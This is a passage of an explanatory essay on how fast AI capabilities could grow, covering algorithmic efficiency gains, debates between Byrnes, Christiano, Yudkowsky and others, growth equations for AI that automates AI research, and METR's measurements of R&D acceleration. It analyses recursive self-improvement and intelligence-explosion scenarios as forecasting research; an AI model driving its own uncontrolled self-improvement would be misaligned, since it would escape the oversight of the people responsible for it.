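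They then compared LSTMs with transformers, the 2017 design behind modern language models, at different amounts of compute. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy loss target and about 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. The results below extrapolate to the compute used in 2023. The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
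|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress comes more in jumps than smooth exponential trends suggest. But most of the transformer's benefit came after 2017. They estimate that the gain was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and more than 350-fold at 2023 levels. One idea therefore produced years of fairly steady gains as developers used more compute.

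*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this in a formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the compute used in training, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose A and T are both 10, so that capability is 100. An invention that raises A to 1,000 changes nothing at first, because T is still 10. Capability then grows with the square of compute and reaches a million when T gets to 1,000. But if T had already been 1,000 when the invention came, capability would have jumped immediately from 10,000 to a million. The same idea can cause a smooth rise or a hundredfold jump, depending on how much compute is already in use.

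These results have limits. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had about 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. They did not test better training data, which might explain some of the 6.5-fold gap between their total and the earlier estimate. Their analysis stops at 2023, before reasoning models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that growing compute may have led researchers to methods that suit large scales. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found others.

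Large ideas have also left little trace in broad measures of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the ECI and applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Record scores rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The method uses no information about dates or compute, so it does not assume a straight line. The paper also puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, higher than earlier estimates. Overall progress can be smooth even when large ideas arrive irregularly, at least when compute is growing steadily and each idea takes years to have its full effect.

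### Steven Byrnes's brain-like AI

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects the next large idea to produce results much faster. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a new kind of AI, based on principles similar to the brain's, will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years. A superintelligent AI, in his sense, can work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

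Byrnes thinks that language models will never be able to carry out large projects alone, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue. He blames the way they learn, which is almost entirely by imitating human text. This makes them capable quickly but gives them little means of going beyond what people already know. People can notice that they don't understand something and work it out. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one together, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes argues that a language model trained without any grammatical text would never do this.

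Byrnes's main evidence that a better method exists is the human brain. He regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome, and people have used that one design to learn farming, science and rocketry. A person can learn to use a remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone redesigning the brain for it. Byrnes expects AGI to learn new jobs the same way, without people or other AIs having to adapt it to each one.

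He also guesses that a single gaming graphics chip would be enough both to train a human-level AI and to run it at human speed. Training it would take less than a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²². Byrnes bases this guess on his views about what the brain computes, but the essay doesn't defend those views. It notes that different algorithms, such as transformers and LSTMs, turn compute into performance at different rates. But the transformer's advantage over LSTMs was smallest when compute was scarce, and Byrnes's guess requires a method with an enormous advantage at small scale.

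Byrnes thinks it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research to make the new AI superintelligent once it is doing anything impressive. The scenario *AI 2027* estimates that crossing the same gap with language models will take millions of person-years. Byrnes reasons that an AI that can't rely on imitation has to learn to think for itself before it is useful at all, and by then most of the hard work is done. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human but little more to bring far beyond it.

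A single training run might even cross the whole range within a week. Self-improvement could shorten the process, but Byrnes doesn't think a sharp takeoff depends on it. He also expects that the new AI won't be widely used beforehand. Training would be so cheap that developers wouldn't need early revenue, and their engineers could achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. He thought the new method would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

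Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain in efficiency equals just under five years of growth in compute, which is less than the ten years needed for a moderate discontinuity. Ten years would require a gain of more than a millionfold. Byrnes's jump would be larger than this calculation implies only if he is right that no amount of compute would let language models reach the same abilities.

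### Whether a weaker version would come first

A commenter replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that the first brain-like AI would probably be a poor, inefficient version that needed a huge cluster of chips. Somebody would have a system on a large cluster that could do big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers could also make the early version useful sooner by combining it with language models or training it partly by imitation, even though brains learn differently. Its progress might then merge into the existing trend.

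The commenter also doubts that a simple idea leads to quick development. A 30-page guide could explain much of what makes modern language models work, but researchers needed many years to get from those ideas to current systems. The brain looks far more complicated than a language model.

Byrnes's comparison with board games is also weaker than it looks, since programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill in both chess and Go. The commenter estimates from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes about 30 to 300 times as much compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, that increase would take about 2.4 to 4 years.

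Developers wouldn't have to wait if they already had enough chips. If human-level AI took 2 × 10²² operations, as Byrnes's guess implies, then 300 times as much would be 6 × 10²⁴, still less than a third of what GPT-4 used. A developer could make that whole increase with old equipment. If the first version instead needed the largest cluster in the world, further progress would have to wait for more chips or better algorithms. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how efficient the first working version is.

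Byrnes argues that anyone who predicts a smooth takeoff has to name something that would slow the new AI down after it becomes impressive but before it becomes superintelligent. The commenter answers that an early system might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that closing this gap would take time. Byrnes anticipates this answer and argues that researchers could search about 100,000 neuroscience papers for any tricks they had missed. This might help, but researchers have not yet been able to work out from those papers how the cortex works.

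Byrnes's prediction is hard to test early because he expects the new method to look like an obscure research topic until shortly before it succeeds. So the lack of impressive brain-like AI is little evidence against him. Progress in language models is more informative. In 2025 Byrnes expected them to remain research aids in the same category as search engines and programming tools. That looks much less likely now that they can complete tasks that take people many hours, and now that METR thinks help from AI probably caused much of Anthropic's recent speed-up.

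Language models might find the missing idea about intelligence themselves. Byrnes says this would barely change his view, because he is mainly concerned with what happens after a person or an AI finds it.

### Whether competition uses up the intermediate steps

Christiano has a more general reason to doubt that one idea will bring AGI suddenly. If a trivial change could make AI ten times as useful, some company would already have made it. Companies compete to find such improvements, so by the time a decisive one is possible, they should already be selling systems that are almost as good. He explains AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as a jump in a field where too few people had been working to make the smaller improvements first. He expects far fewer such surprises with trillions of dollars invested in AI.

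AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed may therefore jump, but value for money need not, because the new gun is also much more expensive. AI Impacts warns that this argument is theoretical, though nuclear weapons seem to fit it.

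Yudkowsky replies that the intermediate steps may not exist. The Wright brothers built an aeroplane that could fly, rather than enlarging one that had almost worked. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Other steps might exist but never affect the economy much, because governments can take years to approve a technology such as self-driving cars.

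Money can only pay for steps that exist and that people know how to look for, but it can make a jump smaller by speeding up the search. If many people are looking for a missing idea, someone will probably find it while chips are relatively scarce, and its first version will be weak. If nobody finds it until companies have many more chips, they can put far more compute behind it. One of Byrnes's examples of a simple invention that came surprisingly late is wheels on suitcases, but far fewer people were working on that than now work on AI.

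But companies may be searching too narrowly. In the Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that the leading developers won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. Even with enormous investment in AI, very different methods could therefore remain almost as neglected as Go once was. This is probably the weakest point in Christiano's argument, since Byrnes expects the jump to come from such a method.

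### What has happened since 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated these questions in 2021 and struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, because Yudkowsky, like Christiano, expects fairly steady progress until shortly before AGI. They eventually settled on whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or higher.

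In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement, according to a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, his post recording the predictions. He had written there that such a result might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. The two forecasts imply a similar figure of 46 per cent, because Yudkowsky had considered the result twice as likely as Christiano had, which doubles the odds of 30 to 70.

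The bet was a poor test of whether progress jumps, as Christiano said at the time. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a surprise there would reveal little about fields where many people had. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had managed. AI won gold sooner than Christiano expected, but without a clear leap in ability. However, *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI said its model used only general-purpose techniques, so the result was more than a specialised program's success in one contest.

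Other developments since 2021 mostly fit Christiano's view. Reasoning models were the clearest candidate for a decisive new idea, and their initial jump on the ECI equalled about nine months of progress. Language models also became useful for serious work long before they could do everything a person can, and software companies changed their behaviour because of Claude Mythos although AGI had not arrived. This is evidence against the idea that AI will remain a curiosity until the last missing part is found. It is much weaker evidence about whether a different method could still overtake language models, because the record of smooth progress comes almost entirely from one family of systems.

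### Continual learning as the missing part

Many people think the missing part is continual learning. Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before release. The model can use information it receives during a task, but the weights don't store it. An employee who couldn't remember previous days could still do many short jobs well, but would struggle to become an expert in a company's business.

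Byrnes expects brain-like AI to learn continually, which would make it hard to test, because it could fail to understand something during the test and work it out afterwards. In another article, which readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed, he argues that training by imitation can't produce a true continual learner. One of those readers called continual learning the main bottleneck to huge changes in science and the economy. The reader argued that today's narrowly superhuman systems are all continual learners in their own fields, so a general continual learner would quickly become superintelligent.

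One skeptic in the discussion pointed out that every new model already learns from experience during reinforcement learning, and this has not caused runaway progress. Another suspected that the obstacles are now more practical and economic than technical. Developers replace their models every few months, so a company that let its copy learn on the job would have to start again with each new version. Both sides agreed that current models lack true continual learning.

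These informal comments include no measurements of how well any 2026 system learns after release, but they suggest how the ability could arrive gradually. One reader imagined an AI that learns 100 times more slowly than a person, so it needs 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person learns from 5 to 10. If each demonstration lasts ten minutes, 1,000 of them take about 167 hours. If the AI improved enough to need only 100, teaching it the task would take about 17 hours, and if it needed only 10, less than two.

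A company might spend 167 hours teaching an AI a task that thousands of its employees do every day, but not one that comes up only twice a year. As AI learned from fewer examples, more tasks would become worth teaching. The delay between experience and learning could also shrink gradually. If a developer trains a new model every two months on what the previous one did, it already has a kind of continual learning, with a delay of at least two months.

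A jump is more plausible if the inability to learn on the job is holding back many other abilities at once. Most careers depend on this kind of learning, and copies of an AI might be able to share what each one learns. But the time horizon of the best models grew from about 50 minutes to 14 hours in a year without it, so it can't have been essential for tasks of that length. It may matter much more for projects that last months, but there is far less evidence about those.

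### Why a missing idea might not bring much delay

Many people who think language models can't become AGI conclude that AGI must be far away. Alexander argues that this doesn't follow. He compares the wait for a new paradigm with the time since earlier ones, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In one common version,

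chance of waiting more than t years = age ÷ (age + t)

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote. The formula gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important idea within three years and a 50 per cent chance within nine. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25 per cent chance within about 5 years and a 50 per cent chance within about 16. Even someone who is sure that AGI needs such an idea should therefore take seriously the chance that one will arrive in the next few years.

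These figures are rough because Lindy's law uses no knowledge of AI. They also estimate the wait for the next idea as important as the transformer, which might not be the one AGI needs. If AGI needs two or three such ideas, the wait could be much longer. Alexander thinks that, if anything, the law may overstate the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI can increasingly help them.

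Once someone finds the idea, developers might be able to apply it quickly. About five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says most of that time went into scaling up. Developers now have the chips, so they could use a new method to train a model as large as a human brain much sooner.

Alexander uses the chip overhang to argue against a long delay. He expects developers to look for alternatives when language models stop improving, try proposals they already have, and resume progress after a few months of confusion. He thinks the new method would start about where the old one stopped and continue at the same pace, without the jump Byrnes predicts. Byrnes expects the new method to start in obscurity and then go far beyond language models, because he thinks it will be vastly more efficient.

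A longer stall would produce something in between. If language models stopped improving for three years while the compute available for training kept growing 4.1-fold a year, a new method could be trained with about 69 times as much compute as was available when the stall began. AI might then make three years of progress in a few months. Under AI Impacts' definition, that would be catching up rather than a discontinuity, but it would still surprise most people after three years without improvement.

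## How AI that does AI research changes the curve

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good made the argument behind most predictions of an explosion in AI progress. Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

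The argument leaves out how large each improvement is and how long it takes. If each improvement were half as large as the one before, progress would continue forever, but the total gain would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds twice the first improvement.

The feedback can also begin before AI is better than everyone at research. If AI instantly did half the work in a research project, and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would take half as long. If AI did 90 per cent of the work, it would take a tenth as long. The remaining human work limits the speed-up until AI can do everything.

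### A growth equation for AI research

Toby Ord sets out the standard way to put numbers on Good's argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It starts from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which technology improves at this rate:

rate of increase of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant.

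The exponent λ measures the gains from parallel research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they get in each other's way and duplicate work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size keeps improving the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same team improves it by only a fixed amount each year, so growth is linear.

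While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, L depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L equals A multiplied by the amount of compute. If compute stays fixed, the equation becomes:

rate of increase of A = constant × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is exponential if p is exactly 1 and hyperbolic if p is above 1. The percentage growth rate rises if the extra AI researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of the research. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(p−1), so p − 1 is the B in Roodman's formula.

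The three curves below all start at 1 with a growth rate of 100 per cent a year. Growth compounds continuously, so the exponential rises to 2.7 in the first year, not 2.

| Year | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

The last column is A = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2t)^5, where t is the time in years, and A approaches infinity as t approaches 5. The three curves are close together after one year, but after four years the highest is about 165 times the lowest.

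### Doublings of software and doublings of research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a different quantity, called r, in Forethought's report on whether automated research would cause an explosion. It is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. In terms of the growth equation, r is λ ÷ β. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, which makes the two easy to confuse.)

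Both r and p have a threshold of 1, because λ ÷ β is above 1 exactly when λ − β is above 0. But the same r can go with different values of p. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5, but p is only 1.1. Starting from a growth rate of 100 per cent a year, the first curve would reach infinity in five years and the second in ten.

Forethought explains the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, all the later doublings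 would happen within eight months of the start.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Forethought guessed in its March 2025 report that software efficiency was doubling about every six months. Fully automating AI research might shorten that to a month or two, because the chips needed to train a leading model can also run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and probably millions within a few years.

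If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although each doubling takes longer than the last, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought thinks this is perhaps similar to how much leading AI systems have recently improved each year from better software and more chips combined. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the series would reach infinity after about 81 days.

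### Estimates of r

Before AI does all the research, researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI did this for several fields, usually measuring effort by the number of researchers. Forethought collected these results and added rougher estimates for algorithms in general and for hardware.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
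|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| AI chips | about 5 |
| Computer hardware | about 7 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but the margins of error are wide. Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of the software estimates, and its range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing a 28 per cent yearly improvement by roughly 7 per cent yearly growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, though few of those programmers were trying to invent better algorithms.

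A count of researchers also doesn't measure how good they are. The image-recognition figure measures the cost of training a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using each one.

Forethought raises its estimate of r to between about 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers had more chips every year. The final range includes 1, the threshold for acceleration, so the data make acceleration plausible without showing that it would happen. Any r above 1 must eventually fall, since even the best software can get only so much out of a fixed set of chips.

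### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds. Someone has to find a better method, train a model with it and put that model to work before it can help find the next method. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether the curve can reach infinity.

Ord compares this to a microphone placed near a loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the speaker's sound, which comes back out louder each time around. If the two are 30 metres apart, each round takes about a tenth of a second, and the volume rises in steps too short for people to notice. Rounds of AI development can take months or years, so the steps matter much more.

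If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite at every date. The curve can still be super-exponential. For example, if A rises by A² in each round, it goes from 2 to 6, 42 and 1,806 in three rounds.

A true singularity requires rounds of improvement to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet this condition because they add up to two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit. The gain per round can stay constant or even shrink, as long as the gains add up to infinity.

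Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described a case like this in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. The table compares this with a version in which no doubling can take less than three months.

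| Years from the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | no finite value | 32 |
| 5 | no finite value | 512 |

The minimum round length changes nothing until almost the end, when it replaces the singularity with exponential growth of 16-fold a year. Ord expects something like this in AI research. Progress would start out exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. It would accelerate as AI took over more of the work and rounds got shorter, then settle into a much faster exponential once rounds could get no shorter. Finally, it would level off as the software approached its limits.

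Some rounds of improvement are already very short. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and memory, in seconds. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord thinks the quick rounds would soon run out of improvements without progress in the slow ones, because each quick round affects only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

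Forethought argues that training could also get faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could use part of the gain to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the rest to train a system with ten times as much effective compute. Ord agrees that training can become much faster but expects training time to reach a minimum. The two positions are compatible, since rounds could become short enough to fit years of progress into months and still have a minimum length.

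Early measurements can make growth look hyperbolic when it isn't. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after would look like the beginning of a hyperbola, but if the rate kept rising by ten points a month, the curve would never reach infinity. Change could be enormous even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, people would get a decade of progress every year.

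### Whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop

AI researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. A company with a million of them and a fixed number of chips might have far more ideas than it could test, in which case adding more researchers would achieve little.

Much of the transformer's benefit came only as developers used it with more compute. Historical efficiency gains may therefore overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

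The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a simple formula for this, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45

With compute fixed, ten times as much labour speeds up progress by a factor of about 3.5, and 100 times as much by a factor of about 12.6. If labour and compute were useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, extra labour would add nothing once compute ran short.

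Even under the milder formula, the acceleration could stop. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so that p is 1.2. If compute for experiments does not grow, labour's contribution shrinks from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.55, or 0.33, and p falls to 0.93, which is below the threshold. But if better software reduces the compute needed to run each experiment at the same rate as it reduces the compute needed to run each AI researcher, the same chips can run more of both, and p goes back up to 1.2.

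The disagreement is therefore largely about whether better software reduces the compute that experiments need. Forethought points out that if researchers could train a model as large as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A large AI workforce could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose the most informative tests and stop each one as soon as the answer is clear.

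Efficiency gains let researchers run more experiments on the same chips only if small experiments remain informative. If each new method has to be tested on a model about as large as the best one available, the gains go into larger models and experiments never take less compute. The transformer's advantage was much smaller at low compute, so researchers who tested only small models would have underestimated it. Nobody has yet run AI research with a large automated workforce and a fixed number of chips, so the evidence on both sides is indirect.

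### David Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He says predictions of such an explosion rest on implausible assumptions about growth. Growth like that would be extraordinary, so he thinks the claim needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have given.

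One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This effect is real, but the growth equation already includes it as β. Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more researchers than the previous one. If every doubling had also doubled the research workforce, progress would have accelerated strongly. The loop slows down only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last.

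Thorstad also argues that improving one part of a process helps less and less as other parts become bottlenecks. This is his strongest objection, because both the minimum length of a round and the supply of compute for experiments could be bottlenecks. But a bottleneck only sets a maximum speed, which might be far above the current one.

Physical limits are another obstacle, since chips can't shrink forever and they use a lot of energy. Forethought replies that there is no good reason to expect these limits to stop AI just above human ability, because people were simply the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science. Training the first AI able to automate research will also probably take far more compute than a human brain uses while a person grows up, so software should have plenty of room to improve. Ord is more cautious and lists several limits that could stop progress early,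 such as a lack of training data on subjects that people rarely write about.

Thorstad's final objection is that huge increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess. The gains look steady partly because of how performance is measured, since a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The growth equation also avoids the problem because it uses the number of AI researchers the chips can run, regardless of their intelligence.

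But the case for an explosion has a gap because, as Ord points out, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence. A million researchers of ordinary ability can test many ideas and still miss one that a better researcher would have seen. Ord regards the model as a minimum, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but nobody has a good equation for that.

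The replies weaken Thorstad's argument that acceleration is implausible more than they weaken his demand for evidence. In 2026 researchers began to measure the feedback directly, though over a far smaller range than the explosion he disputes would cover.

### What AI can do alone with a research budget

In July 2026 METR published a study that compared AI agents with human researchers by cost. It introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. AI tends to do better on small budgets and people on large ones, so a higher horizon means a more capable AI. If the AI never falls behind at any budget, the horizon is infinite, and that kind of AI research is automated by many definitions.

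METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Based on interviews with two regular contributors, it estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to make training 1 per cent faster, at a cost of roughly $2,500. It then had AI agents try to improve a record-setting program from March 2026, which trained the model in about 86 seconds. The agents' runs cost more than $10,000 in total.

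GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvements. Their best scores came from random variation between runs and disappeared when METR repeated the tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Horizons across all the models ranged from zero to about $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of 1.2 per cent, or about one second.

An agent that beats a person on the first $1,000 spent can't simply repeat its success with the next $1,000. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples cheaply and then runs out, while a person can continue higher up.

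The results probably understate what AI contributes to research, because METR tested agents without human help. Its setup was also inefficient, with experiments making up about 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. But NanoGPT is easier for AI than most research, because it is tiny compared with leading models, has a clear score and is cheap to test. Developers might also have trained the tested models on the contest.

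The typical improvement from each human contribution had stayed about the same since January 2025, and the effort behind each one apparently had too. Steady effort that produces steady percentage gains corresponds to a β close to 0 in the growth equation, which would mean that ideas aren't getting harder to find. METR found this surprising, and the evidence is weak because the effort figures come from the two interviews and an AI's guesses.

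### How much faster AI makes researchers

Studies of people working with AI give much larger numbers, but their results vary widely. A METR trial, described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 per cent slower in the first half of 2025. METR started a larger trial with newer tools that August, but later judged the data too unreliable to show the current effect.

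Later estimates come mainly from surveys. In one published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap makes sense if people use AI for many tasks that weren't worth doing before. Respondents thought AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

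Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains, around fourfold with Claude Mythos Preview. But METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging such gains.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. AI can write long programs where short ones would do, and because code now takes less work to write, researchers may test ideas they would once have rejected.

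Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold rise in code output still implies researchers are more than twice as productive. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If coding became instant, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects, and so produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise exceeds that limit, so researchers must be using extra code in place of other work. To estimate productivity from this, Kwa needs further economic assumptions, which some colleagues at METR dispute.

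### The measured speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence on actual progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on unreleased models, compute and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

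The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from other developers. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less specialised in benchmarks than its competitors'.

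METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in training compute. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

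Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public figures are therefore much better evidence of a speed-up than of AI having caused it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had predicted a much smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3. Mowshowitz also points out that the scores of unreleased models make it much harder to explain the rise as a single jump at Claude Mythos.

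Doubling overall progress would require much more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), who did not take part in METR's assessment, works backwards from its result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute kept growing as before, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and assumes that AI made software progress two to three times as fast.

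Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally. With a fixed supply of compute for experiments, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final guess is that labour has to increase about tenfold, equivalent to every researcher doing ten days' work each day. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra's figure depends on several rough assumptions and Anthropic's on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts.

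Tadepalli disputes the assumption about compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, but doubling both labour and research compute doubles its speed. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below 50 per cent. METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because companies use separate compute for experiments.

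If AI labour caused most of the acceleration, the feedback could continue inside a company with the chips it already has. If about half of the acceleration came from extra research compute, the company would also need more chips to continue it, and chips take far longer to make than software.

Even on METR's figures, the study of AI agents working alone and the assessment of Anthropic are consistent. The modest expenditure horizon is for AI working without human help on one small problem, whereas Anthropic's researchers can choose the problems, correct the AI's mistakes and use stronger models than the ones METR tested on NanoGPT.

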